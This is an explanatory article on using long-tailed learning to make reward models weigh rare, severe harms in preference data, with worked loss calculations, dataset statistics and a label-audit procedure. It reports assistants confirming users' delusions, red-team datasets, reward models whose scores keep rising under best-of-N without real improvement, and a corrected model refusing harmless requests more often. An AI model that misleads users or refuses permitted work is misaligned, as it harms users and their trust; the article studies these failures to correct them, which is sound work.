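# Rare but severe harms in preference data: using long-tailed learning to train reward models

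## How reward models learn, and what long-tailed learning corrects

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number, the score. Companies that build AI assistants train reward models to give higher scores to the responses people preferred, then use the scores to train the assistant. Most of those preferences concern everyday qualities such as accuracy or tone. Few depend on whether a response could cause severe harm, for instance by giving usable instructions for making a poison. A reward model can therefore match people's preferences in most comparisons and still misjudge the few that involve severe harm, where errors matter most.

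Long-tailed learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with data like this, where a few categories contain most of the examples and many others have only a handful each. Its methods come mainly from image recognition, and few researchers have tried them on reward models.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss

Reward models learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a person or another AI model judged better. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response refuses and mentions the legal risks, while the other gives a full, well-organized answer. Annotators would prefer the full answer if asked which response is more helpful, but the refusal if asked which is less harmful.

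The label gives the winner but no margin of victory. To get from labels to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It takes the score gap, meaning the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's score, and converts it into a probability that an annotator would prefer the first response. The conversion uses the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The Bradley-Terry loss is then

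loss = −log σ(score gap)

and training adjusts the network to make the average of this loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The gap is 1.5, the probability is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If the network reversed the scores, the gap would be −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70. The size of the loss's slope, which is 1 minus the probability, determines how strongly the pair influences the network's training. It is 0.18 in the correct case and 0.82 in the wrong one, so misjudged pairs have more influence, but it never exceeds 1 for any pair.

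The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 on its own does not mean that a response is safe. The loss also does not depend on how severe a harm is. At the same gap, a pair whose rejected response explains how to make a nerve agent produces the same loss as a pair whose rejected response is merely wordy.

### How the score steers a policy

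The policy is the language model that developers train or select with these scores. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling, in which the policy writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm uses the scores to change the policy itself, making high-scoring responses more likely. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the usual objective as the expected reward minus β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a penalty that measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model.

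The policy that maximizes that objective gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by e^(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. With β at 0.5, a harmful response whose score is one point too high becomes about 7.4 times as likely as it should be, relative to other responses. Best-of-N sampling has a similar weakness, because one overrated response among a hundred is enough to determine the output. Both procedures select for high scores, so they tend to find responses that the reward model overrates, even when few training pairs cover such responses.

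Dai and colleagues used a cost model that scores only harm alongside a reward model for helpfulness. They wanted the policy to earn as much reward as possible while keeping every response under a cost limit. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead, using a penalty that adapts as the average changes. The average can stay under the limit while the policy still fails badly on a few prompts.

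### Reward models in 2026

Shan and Shao still call reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant way to align language models, but developers now combine human comparisons with other signals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, as aimed at the values in Claude's constitution, a document of written principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says this document plays a crucial role in training. The system card also reports that paid workers contribute preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Some alignment training uses no scores. Anthropic found in 2026 that training on AI-written documents about the constitution, or on stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved alignment, and that the improvement lasted through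 later reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 (2026) lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its alignment improvements for GPT-6 Astra ranged from the composition of the pre-training data to the grading of responses during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes the method that departs furthest from the classic recipe. The developers train the model to judge responses as well as write them, and say this requires only a minimal set of human annotations.

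AI feedback often still uses preference pairs, but a model replaces the human annotator. In one procedure in *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a model receives Claude's whole constitution and several candidate responses, explains in two or three sentences which response is best, and then names it. The paper also uses rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A grader scores a response on each criterion, and the reward is typically the weighted sum of the scores.

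Rubrics are attractive where harms are rare because a developer can manually give a large weight to a criterion about a severe harm, however seldom that harm appears in the data. But the weight helps only if the grader recognises the harm, and the criteria may themselves come from preference data. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a rubric generator that is rewarded when its rubric ranks the report people preferred above the one they rejected. Such a generator would be trained on no more examples of a rare harm than an ordinary reward model. Rubrics therefore do not solve the problem by themselves, since it can remain in the grader or the rubric generator.

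### Why 0.1% of the pairs barely counts

Take 100,000 preference pairs, 100 of which form a group that turns on one severe harm. (The share is only an illustration; real shares need measuring.) Let the average loss on the other pairs be 0.40, and let the network get the whole group wrong, with a gap of −1.5 and a loss of 1.70 on each pair. The average loss is

0.999 × 0.40 + 0.001 × 1.70 = 0.4013

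If the network learned the group well, reducing its loss to 0.20, the average loss would fall to 0.3998. Reducing the loss on the ordinary pairs by less than half a percent would lower the average by the same amount.

The push on the network is just as lopsided. If an ordinary pair pushes with an average strength of 0.3 and each misjudged pair in the group with 0.82, the group supplies about 0.27% of the total push, which is more than its share of the data but still very little. Training also uses small batches, and with 64 pairs per batch, about 94% of batches contain no pair from the group.

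The rare pairs' small influence does not always lead to a bad result, because the network may learn most of what it needs from common pairs, for example if many of them already favour polite refusals of dangerous requests. The danger is greater where the rare pairs favour the opposite kind of answer from the common ones. If full, well-organised answers usually win, such an answer to the would-be serial killer will tend to score well too, and a hundred rare pairs may not be enough to correct that.

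Average accuracy hides the failure almost completely. Suppose the reward model ranks 75% of ordinary pairs correctly. Its overall accuracy is 74.9% if it ranks every pair in the rare group incorrectly and 75.0% if it ranks them all correctly. A test set of 10,000 pairs would include only about ten from the group, and chance alone would shift overall accuracy by about 0.4 points.

The difference is clear in the balanced error, which averages the groups' error rates regardless of group size. With two groups, ordinary pairs and pairs involving the harm, the balanced error is 62.5% in the first case and 12.5% in the second. It corrects for rarity but not severity, because it gives a group of trivial mistakes the same weight as a group of deadly ones.

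### What image recognition found

Researchers who sort images into classes met the same difficulty earlier. They call the common classes the head of the dataset and the rare ones the tail. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (Zhang, Almpanidis and colleagues, 2024) states the field's aim as much better accuracy on the tail with about the same accuracy on the head. One standard test is ImageNet-LT, a reduced version of the ImageNet photograph collection. It has 115,800 training images in 1,000 classes, which contain between 5 and 1,280 images each. The test set has the same number of images in every class, so overall accuracy is 100% minus the balanced error.

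Plain training does badly on the tail. Li, Cheung and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting Logit in Gaussian Form for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, measured 64.9% accuracy on classes with more than 100 training images and 11.3% on classes with 20 or fewer. They trace part of this gap to the loss, which makes every image raise the score of its own class and lower the scores of all the others. The score of a class with five images is raised by those five and lowered by more than 100,000 others, though many of these lower it only a tiny amount. Bhat, More and colleagues (2024), in *Prior2Posterior*, explain that the network learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like, and so favours common classes.

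Four kinds of long-tailed learning methods matter for reward models. One is reweighting, which multiplies the loss on each example by a factor that is larger for rarer classes. Li and colleagues warn that large factors can make the network overfit the rare classes, and that giving extra weight to difficult or rare examples can also amplify the effect of wrong labels.

Logit adjustment shifts the raw class scores, or logits, by an amount that depends on how common each class is. Developers can build the shift into the loss or apply it after training, and in theory it minimizes balanced error.

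Decoupled training first trains the whole network without rebalancing the data. It then freezes the backbone, the large part that turns an input into a vector, and retrains only the small final layer on class-balanced data. The method relies on the finding that the first stage already produces good vectors, so most of the correction can happen in the final layer. Engineers also call this layer a head, a term unrelated to head classes.

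Tail prototypes are stored vectors that represent rare classes, and the network compares new cases to them. A related approach keeps a memory bank of features and uses it to supplement the limited information in the tail examples.

The table gives typical results. The first four rows show earlier results, and the last row comes from *Semantic-guided Fine-tuning of Foundation Model for Long-tailed Visual Recognition* (Peng, Zhang and Cheung, 2025), whose method is called Sage. LDAM-DRW, in the second row, uses a wider margin for rare classes and adds reweighting late in training.

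| Method | Backbone | Accuracy on ImageNet-LT | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | ResNet-50 | 44.51% | Li and colleagues, own run |
| LDAM-DRW | ResNet-50 | 49.96% | Li and colleagues, own run |
| Logit adjustment | ResNet-50 | 51.11% | Li and colleagues, copied from the method's original paper |
| Decoupling | ResNet-50 | 51.68% | Li and colleagues, own run, with blended training images added |
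| Sage (2025) | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 78.8% | Peng and colleagues, own run |

The four older results use the same backbone but not the same full set-up, so their order means little. Li and colleagues themselves list decoupling at 47.70% in their breakdown of accuracy by class size, and Peng and colleagues quote 47.3% and 47.7% for two versions of it. Plain training reaches 48.63% in the comparison by Bhat and colleagues, four points above the figure in the table. The gains on the tail are more convincing than the ranking. In the runs by Li and colleagues, LDAM-DRW raised tail accuracy from 11.3% to 30.4% but lowered head accuracy from 64.9% to 58.6%.

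Sage reaches 74.8% on the tail, and most of that gain comes from starting with CLIP, a model already trained on a vast number of captioned images from the web. Sage fine-tunes CLIP with a logit-adjusted loss. Peng and colleagues list another method that trains a network of the same design from scratch and gets 60.9% overall and 41.0% on the tail. Many things that are rare in ImageNet-LT are presumably not rare on the web.

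Prior training helps less on chest X-rays. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) kept the natural mix of conditions in its X-ray test set, as an auditor of a deployed system would want. For a network trained from scratch, logit adjustment raised the accuracy averaged over classes from 13.6% to 24.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 41.0% to 22.2%. Both measures were worse when training started from CLIP. With CLIP, logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest conditions from 0% to 11.3% and lowered it on the most common from 31.9% to 15.6%. On blood cell images, overall accuracy fell by only about one point. A balanced benchmark such as ImageNet-LT does not directly measure this loss in overall accuracy, because it does not weight the common classes as they occur in use.

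Reward models also start from large pretrained networks. They may resemble the photograph case if the pretraining text covers the rare harms well, or the X-ray case if it does not. An image classifier gives each class its own score, so a researcher can raise the score of a rare class. A reward model gives each response a single score, and if both responses in a pair belong to the same group, adding the same amount to that group's scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. Someone also has to define the groups, because the label on a preference pair records which response won, not the type of harm. These differences leave open whether any method that worked on images carries over to pairwise scores and rare harms.

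## How rare severe harms are in preference data, and whether their labels are right

Measuring how rare severe harms are in preference data requires more than one count, because the data can contain few pairs that teach a reward model about these harms for three reasons. Users may rarely send prompts that could lead to a severely harmful response. The policy may answer nearly all of those prompts safely, so annotators compare two harmless responses. And when one response is harmful, the annotator may choose on other grounds, such as detail or tone, so the label carries no information about the harm.

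These shortages compound. Suppose 100 of 100,000 prompts make a severe harm possible, and the policy responds harmfully to them 5% of the time. If a developer draws two independent responses to each prompt, the chance that exactly one is harmful is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 9.5%, so the 100 prompts yield nine or ten useful pairs. If annotators overlook the harm in a third of those pairs, about six correct labels remain. A developer who counted only prompts would overestimate the number of correct labels by a factor of about sixteen.

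The remedies differ too. Collecting more dangerous prompts adds few harmful responses if the policy refuses all of those prompts. Sampling from a model that refuses less often adds harmful responses, but this does not help if annotators prefer them.

### Harm in deployed assistants

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, counted one family of harms in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They looked for conversations in which the assistant might distort a user's picture of reality, replace the user's moral judgment with its own, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. They call this disempowerment potential, because a transcript seldom shows whether the user came to harm. One language model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated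 the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe. Confirming a user's delusion about a government plot, for example, would count as severe reality distortion.

About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, received that rating. Severe cases of the other two types were rarer, but each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Such conversations were about four times as common as those with the assistant's most common severe failure.

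The harms also cluster by topic. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A preference dataset full of coding and mathematics would contain few such cases, even if its developers sampled it without bias from real traffic.

These rates are rough. The rating model came within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can still confuse moderate with severe. Because the true rate is so low, even a few false alarms can greatly inflate the count. If the model wrongly rated just 0.05% of harmless conversations as severe, those errors would account for about 750 of the 1,140. Sharma and colleagues warn against reading their figures as precise estimates. They also removed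 conversations in which the user had malicious intent, so the count leaves out requests for poisons or weapons.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers a different group, users in a mental-health crisis. The company estimated that about 0.07% of weekly active users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show possible suicidal planning or intent, according to Investing.com's report *OpenAI enhances ChatGPT's responses to mental health concerns*. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people. This percentage is not comparable to the similar 0.076% from Claude.ai, because OpenAI counted people, whatever the assistant replied, while the Claude.ai study counted conversations in which the assistant's replies were at fault.

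Harmful replies are also getting rarer. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 update reduced undesired responses in these conversations by 65–80%. In August 2026 Transluce, an independent evaluator, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between users in crisis and 77 model variants. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes responded poorly to less obvious cases, such as creative writing and roleplay about suicide.

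This is good for users, but it leaves fewer useful pairs for training reward models. An 80% improvement would cut the 5% in the example above to 1%, and the 100 dangerous prompts would then yield two useful pairs instead of nine or ten. Those two would probably come from the ambiguous cases, where annotators are also more likely to disagree.

Developers' safety tests cannot supply the missing rates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental-health tests around cases its models were getting wrong, so their error rates do not represent those in ordinary traffic.

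### User feedback and general-purpose datasets

Some developers train reward models on users' follow-up messages instead of paid comparisons. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did this with WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and language models. A language model first classified 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Most satisfied users just move on to their next request. Explicit feedback is therefore scarce in general, not only about harm, and it comes mostly from dissatisfied users, including those who are unhappy that the model refused.

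General-purpose preference datasets contain few unsafe items of any kind. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) examined five widely used open datasets with automatic labels, and a safety classifier rated 95–98% of the data safe. The largest general-purpose set, TuluDPO, has 272,898 pairs, so the other 2–5% would be roughly 5,500 to 13,600 pairs. It is unknown how many of these involve severe harm, or how often the harm decided which response was preferred. The Claude.ai results suggest that personal harms would concentrate in requests for advice, which make up 3.1% of TuluDPO, compared with 16.7% for mathematics and 12.4% for coding.

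### Datasets built for safety

Safety researchers make up for the shortage by writing dangerous prompts. In 2022 Anthropic released HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, along with a red-team dataset in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) took most of its questions from that red-team data and used Alpaca-7B, an early open model with weak safeguards, to answer them. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled 55.36% of the answers unsafe.

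Harm is therefore common in BeaverTails, but some categories are much more common than others. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) reports the counts for the dataset's larger version, and the table shows those for the training portion. The shares are based on an estimate of about 300,600 labelled answers in that portion, which assumes that 44.64% of them are safe, as in the whole dataset. An answer can belong to several categories, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

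| Category | Labelled answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 134,185 | 44.6% |
| Violence, aiding and abetting, incitement | 79,544 | 26.5% |
| Non-violent unethical behaviour | 59,992 | 20.0% |
| Financial crime, property crime, theft | 28,769 | 9.6% |
| Hate speech, offensive language | 27,127 | 9.0% |
| Discrimination, stereotypes, injustice | 24,006 | 8.0% |
| Drugs, weapons, banned substances | 16,724 | 5.6% |
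| Privacy violation | 14,774 | 4.9% |
| Controversial topics, politics | 9,233 | 3.1% |
| Sexually explicit content | 6,876 | 2.3% |
| Misinformation about ethics, laws and safety | 3,835 | 1.3% |
| Animal abuse | 3,480 | 1.2% |
| Terrorism, organised crime | 2,457 | 0.8% |
| Self-harm | 2,024 | 0.7% |
| Child abuse | 1,664 | 0.6% |

The largest harm category has 48 times as many items as the smallest. This is less imbalanced than ImageNet-LT, where the ratio is 256, but the three smallest categories (terrorism, self-harm and child abuse) are among the most serious.

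Each of these labels applies to a single answer, not a preference pair. The full dataset's 333,963 labels cover only 99,734 different answers to 16,851 prompts, because on average more than three people labelled each answer. If the annotators had always agreed, the 1,664 child-abuse labels would cover about 500 different answers, or about 80 prompts at the dataset's average of six answers per prompt. Disagreement would raise the number of answers, but the examples would still be far less varied than 1,664 separate answers.

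Ji and colleagues separately collected 361,903 comparisons, each with one label for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. The table does not show how many of those comparisons involve child abuse, because an answer may appear in several comparisons or none.

A later dataset from the same group adds severity. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, collected 265,000 labelled answers and 166,800 preference pairs, with 19 harm categories and three severity levels:

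- Minor harm means slight personal discomfort or a limited effect on society. It breaks no law, and people can deal with it themselves.
- Moderate harm can mean serious damage to individuals, even death. It may break the law and requires the government or professionals to step in.
- Severe harm affects groups, with large-scale casualties, economic losses or environmental damage that call for a national or international response.

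By these definitions, an answer that leads one person to suicide counts as a moderate harm. A developer who used the severe level to define the rare group would leave out most of the mental-health harms that OpenAI was trying to prevent.

The mix of severity levels does not reflect real use either, because the researchers asked a language model to write three prompts at a time, from minor to severe, in every category. The levels are also hard to tell apart. A harm classifier trained on these labels detected 94% of unsafe answers but identified only 64% of the severe ones as severe. It may still have classified many of the rest as unsafe at a lower level, which would be a smaller error than missing them altogether.

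### Approval of harmful conversations

A small group of labels is still useful if the labels are correct, but the Claude.ai study gives reason to doubt that they are. Sharma and colleagues looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential were rated thumbs-up more often than average, for all three types of disempowerment.

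They then looked at cases where the transcript showed signs of actual harm. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's words, or adopted its moral judgments, against their own values. Many of these users expressed regret. Approval was above average where users had come to believe something false. Users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but those who believe a delusion have no reason to complain about it.

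This result is limited because users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better reply. It also pools moderate and severe cases, so severe cases alone may show a different pattern. The pattern did hold across topics, which makes it less likely that a few popular topics explain it.

Thumbs-up rates matter here only if the preference carries over into a reward model, and Sharma and colleagues tested one. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example by asking the assistant for a moral verdict, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. For each, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses, and Opus marked which were disempowering. They then used best-of-N sampling with a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses.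 For comparison, they used two artificial selectors, one that avoided disempowering responses whenever it could and one that always chose them.

Selecting responses with the standard reward model did not change the rate of disempowering responses by much. A model that penalised this harm could easily have lowered the rate, since it had up to 32 responses to choose from. The standard model's scores may have been unrelated to the harm, making its selection effectively random in this respect, or it may have scored disempowering responses higher on some prompts and lower on others, so that the effects cancelled out. Either way, selecting with it did not protect against these responses, although the thumbs-up data would lead one to expect it to score them more favourably than it did.

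The test was narrow. The prompts were artificial and selected to be difficult, models from one company wrote, answered and graded them, and the researchers tested only one reward model. They also defined disempowerment so broadly that a direct answer to a moral question could count, though some people would want a direct answer. A reward model that neither favours nor penalises such answers may still strongly penalise instructions for making a nerve agent.

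### Refusals with the wrong label

*WildReward* provides more direct evidence that wrong labels damage a reward model. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when a model rightly refused a dangerous request, and that taking these complaints at face value would label the refusals as bad responses. They used a language model to find and correct these cases, which changed about 572 of 186,000 labels, or 0.3%. They then trained a second reward model without the correction and compared the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly on RM-Bench, a public test for reward models.

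| Type of test pair | With corrected labels | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous request, refusal is right | 90.4 | 28.5 |
| Harmless request, helpful answer is right | 72.0 | 97.0 |
| Chat | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Mathematics | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Code | 65.8 | 64.8 |

Accuracy on chat, mathematics and code changed by a point or less, as one would expect from so few labels, but accuracy on dangerous requests rose by 62 points. The difference is probably because the dataset has few other examples of refusals, so the 572 labels, though a tiny part of the data, provided much of what the model could learn about refusing.

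The correction lowered accuracy on harmless requests in the safety part of the test from 97% to 72%, so the corrected model gave the higher score to an unnecessary refusal far more often. Average accuracy over the two safety rows still rose from 63% to 81%.

The experiment's results do not apply directly to ordinary reward models, because Peng and colleagues trained theirs on a four-step scale of user satisfaction, without preference pairs or the Bradley-Terry loss. They tested the correction on only one 4-billion-parameter model and did not report how much results varied between runs.

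### Why average accuracy hides swapped labels

Paid annotators make mistakes too. In BeaverTails, two crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful. If there is always a right answer, and all annotators are equally reliable and err independently, 60.91% agreement means that each is wrong about 27% of the time. Ji and colleagues required safe answers to rank above unsafe ones, so most of this disagreement presumably concerns pairs where both answers are safe or both are harmful. When both are harmful, annotators must judge which harm is worse, and a reward model needs those judgments to learn about severity.

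*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how much label error can go unnoticed by training reward models on HH-RLHF with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a random share of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The score gap was more sensitive. For the model with 86 million parameters, it halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong, and for the model with 2 billion, when about 33% were.

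The Bradley-Terry model explains why accuracy and the score gap behave differently. If annotators prefer the safer of two responses 80% of the time, the matching score gap is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowers the safer response's win rate to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% and the matching gap to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The gap shrinks by about a quarter but remains positive, so the model still ranks the pair correctly.

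Now suppose all the errors fall in one group that makes up 1% of the data, and every label in it is wrong. The safer response then wins only 20% of the time in that group, and the gap becomes −1.39. If the model can tell the group apart from other pairs, it learns to score the less safe response higher there.

Because the group is so small, average accuracy barely reflects the change. For example, a model might correctly rank 70% of the 9,900 ordinary pairs in a test set and 90 of the 100 pairs from the group, for an overall accuracy of 70.2%. If training on flipped labels leaves it ranking only 10 of those 100 correctly, overall accuracy drops to 69.4%. Wu saw about the same 0.8-point loss from harmless-looking random errors.

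Even that small drop would appear only if the test labels were correct. Developers often set aside part of the training data for testing, and the group's labels would be flipped there too. The model's 90 wrong rankings would then count as right, and accuracy would stay at 70.2%. The balanced error would also stay at 20%, whereas with correct test labels it would rise to 60%.

This calculation is an inference, because Wu never swapped labels by type of harm. Wu did find that it matters which pairs are mislabeled. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. In a best-of-N test, a model trained with half its labels swapped chose no better than chance, but the scores it gave its choices kept rising with N, which a developer watching only those scores would have mistaken for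 steady progress.

### Why the labels come before the weights

Reweighting gives a rare group more influence, whichever way its labels point. Consider 100 pairs in which the model scores both responses equally. The slope of the Bradley-Terry loss is then 0.5 for each pair, so a correct label pushes towards the right order with strength 0.5 and a wrong one pushes against it equally hard. If a share e of the labels is wrong and each pair has weight w, the net push towards the right order is

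100 × w × 0.5 × (1 − 2e)

Extra weight makes the net push larger but doesn't change its direction, which depends on whether more than half of the labels are wrong. If 20% are wrong, a weight of 50 takes the push from 30 to 1,500. If 70% are wrong, the same weight takes it from −20 to −1,000.

Upweighting a tail whose labels are mostly wrong therefore makes the reward model worse. At ordinary weight, common pairs that favour polite refusals may outweigh a mislabelled group and protect the model from it, but a high weight can remove that protection. Even when most labels are right, a large weight encourages the network to memorise individual mistakes, a risk that Li and colleagues described for images.

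### Auditing the labels

Rare groups are small, so a developer can have people reread all or most of the examples in them. The following procedure is based on the failures described above.

1. Count prompts, harmful responses and deciding pairs separately for each type of harm. Count distinct prompts and answers, not rows. Where a dataset has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, as BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF do, the pairs on which the two labels disagree are the most informative, because there the harm has to outweigh a more helpful answer.

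2. Use a classifier to find candidates, then also read a random sample of what it passed over. If 3,000 such pairs contain no case, the true rate is probably below 0.1% (the 95% limit is about 3 divided by the sample size). In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that could still mean nearly 100 missed cases, as many as the whole group in the earlier example.

3. Have at least two qualified people judge each pair afresh, with the original label hidden and the responses in random order. Asking them to confirm an existing label is a poor check. Wu had 50 people choose between AI responses and explain their choices, and secretly showed them the response they had rejected on 200 occasions. They failed to notice 91% of the time, and often defended the response they had not chosen. Reviewers should say whether each response is harmful, and how badly, before they say which one the assistant should give.

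4. Calculate the error rate for each group, with its uncertainty. If 20 of 100 labels are wrong, the 95% interval runs from about 13% to 29%. If 4 of 20 are wrong, it runs from about 8% to 42%, which leaves little room below the point where extra weight does harm.

5. Look for a common cause. Complaints about refusals, and approval from users who were misled, push many labels in the same direction, so more data from the same source will repeat the error. Correct these labels, and set aside pairs on which qualified reviewers cannot agree.

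6. Use other reward models to find suspicious pairs, but do not let them delete any. Djuhera and colleagues found that an independent reward model contradicted the recorded preference in 20–30% of pairs in four of their five datasets. They dropped such pairs from their own mixture, and general performance improved. But their benchmarks covered knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code and following instructions, and would hardly have shown a loss on severe harms. If the independent model shares the blind spot, this filter removes the very pairs that could correct it.

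7. Retrain with the corrected labels at their ordinary weight before trying any other method. Test the result on pairs that reviewers have relabelled and that played no part in training, including harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. In *WildReward*, correcting 0.3% of the labels did most of what a developer might have hoped to get from reweighting, and only the harmless requests revealed what it cost.

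## Defining the rare groups and setting the cost of each error

In image recognition, rare groups are usually defined by their label. *Improved Balanced Classification with Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions* (Cortes, Mohri and Zhong, 2025) defines the balanced loss, which many long-tail methods try to minimise, as each error divided by the probability of the true label. An error therefore counts 1,000 on a class that makes up 0.1% of the data and 2 on a class that makes up half of it.

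The label on a preference pair shows only whether the first or second response was preferred, and the order of the responses is arbitrary. If a developer shuffles the order at random, each label makes up half of the data, whatever the pairs are about. The balanced loss then gives every error the same weight, 2, so it corrects nothing. The imbalance is between types of pairs, so anyone who borrows these methods must replace classes with groups.

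The change also limits what extra weight can do. Raising a rare class's weight makes an image classifier predict that class more often in ambiguous cases. A reward model never predicts which group a pair belongs to, so extra weight doesn't have this effect. If 80% of annotators prefer the safer of two responses, the score gap that matches this preference rate is 1.39 whether the pair has a weight of 1 or 1,000. Weights matter only when the network cannot fit all the groups at once or has too few rare pairs to learn them properly.

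### Choosing the groups

The obvious way to group pairs is by type of harm, but the types overlap. Ji and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between economic crime and white-collar crime in PKU-SafeRLHF, and saw a trade-off between making categories fine-grained and keeping them distinct. One of their examples, an answer explaining how to bribe an official, falls under both of those categories and privacy violation. A developer who adds up costs by category would count it three times. Assigning each pair only to its most costly category avoids this.

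Categories are still useful because they reveal failures that an average hides. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails, which are models that flag harmful text. On cases based on Instagram's rules, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. There is no reason to expect reward models to be free of such weaknesses, though theirs may be in different categories.

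Errors within the same category can differ widely in cost, however. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the violence category ranges from a quarrel to ethnic cleansing, and the environmental damage category ranges from badly sorted household waste to the collapse of ecosystems. Grouping by severity puts errors of similar cost together, but it also puts financial fraud and engineered pandemics in the same group, where good results on the more common harm can hide bad results on the other.

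Neither grouping identifies the pairs in which harm has to outweigh helpfulness. In the bribery pair, the other response warns that bribery is illegal and suggests a lawyer, and annotators judged it both more helpful and less harmful. A reward model trained on helpfulness alone could rank that pair correctly. In another pair from the same dataset, both responses comply with a request to steal classified files from a government database, and both carry the severe label, but annotators found one more helpful and the other less harmful. A group defined as "exactly one response is harmful" would include the bribery pair and miss the database pair. A safer approach is to record the severity of both responses and whether the helpfulness and harmlessness labels favor different responses, then build groups from those records.

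Developers can also group pairs by who judged them. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) trains the policy directly, without a reward model, to reduce the loss of the worst-off group when groups of people have different preferences. On synthetic data, this gave a lower worst-group loss than plain training or reweighting. Annotator groups raise a different problem from harm groups, because two groups of people can label the same pair in opposite ways. No single score can satisfy both, so the group weights determine whose judgment prevails. A developer may want to favor one group if, for example, it consists of toxicologists and the pair is about poisons.

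### Missing labels and tiny groups

Most preference datasets have no group labels, and using a classifier to supply them is risky when the group is rare. Ji and colleagues' classifier recognised 64% of severe answers but also wrongly flagged 2.65% of the others as severe. If 100 of 100,000 answers were severe, those rates would give 64 correct flags and about 2,650 false ones, so only 2.4% of the flagged answers would be severe. Upweighting everything flagged would mostly upweight ordinary answers. The false-alarm rate may be lower on everyday chat than on their test set, which is full of harmful answers, but even at a tenth of that rate only about a fifth of the flags would be right. People can read 2,700 flagged answers, and they should do so before anyone assigns weights to them.

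Some methods don't need group labels. *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning* (2023) describes one called JTT, which trains a model to find the examples with high loss and then concentrates on those. In the paper's comparison, JTT and a method that uses group labels both beat standard reinforcement learning. But a correct pair about a rare harm and an ordinary pair with a wrong label can both have a high loss, so someone still has to check the examples JTT finds.

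Groups can also be too small to give reliable estimates. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) sorted harmful responses by category and severity, and at medium severity had only two responses in the hate category and four in self-harm. Two of the four self-harm responses fully addressed the user's request, but the 95% interval around that 50% rate runs from about 7% to 93%, too wide for the estimate to be of much use.

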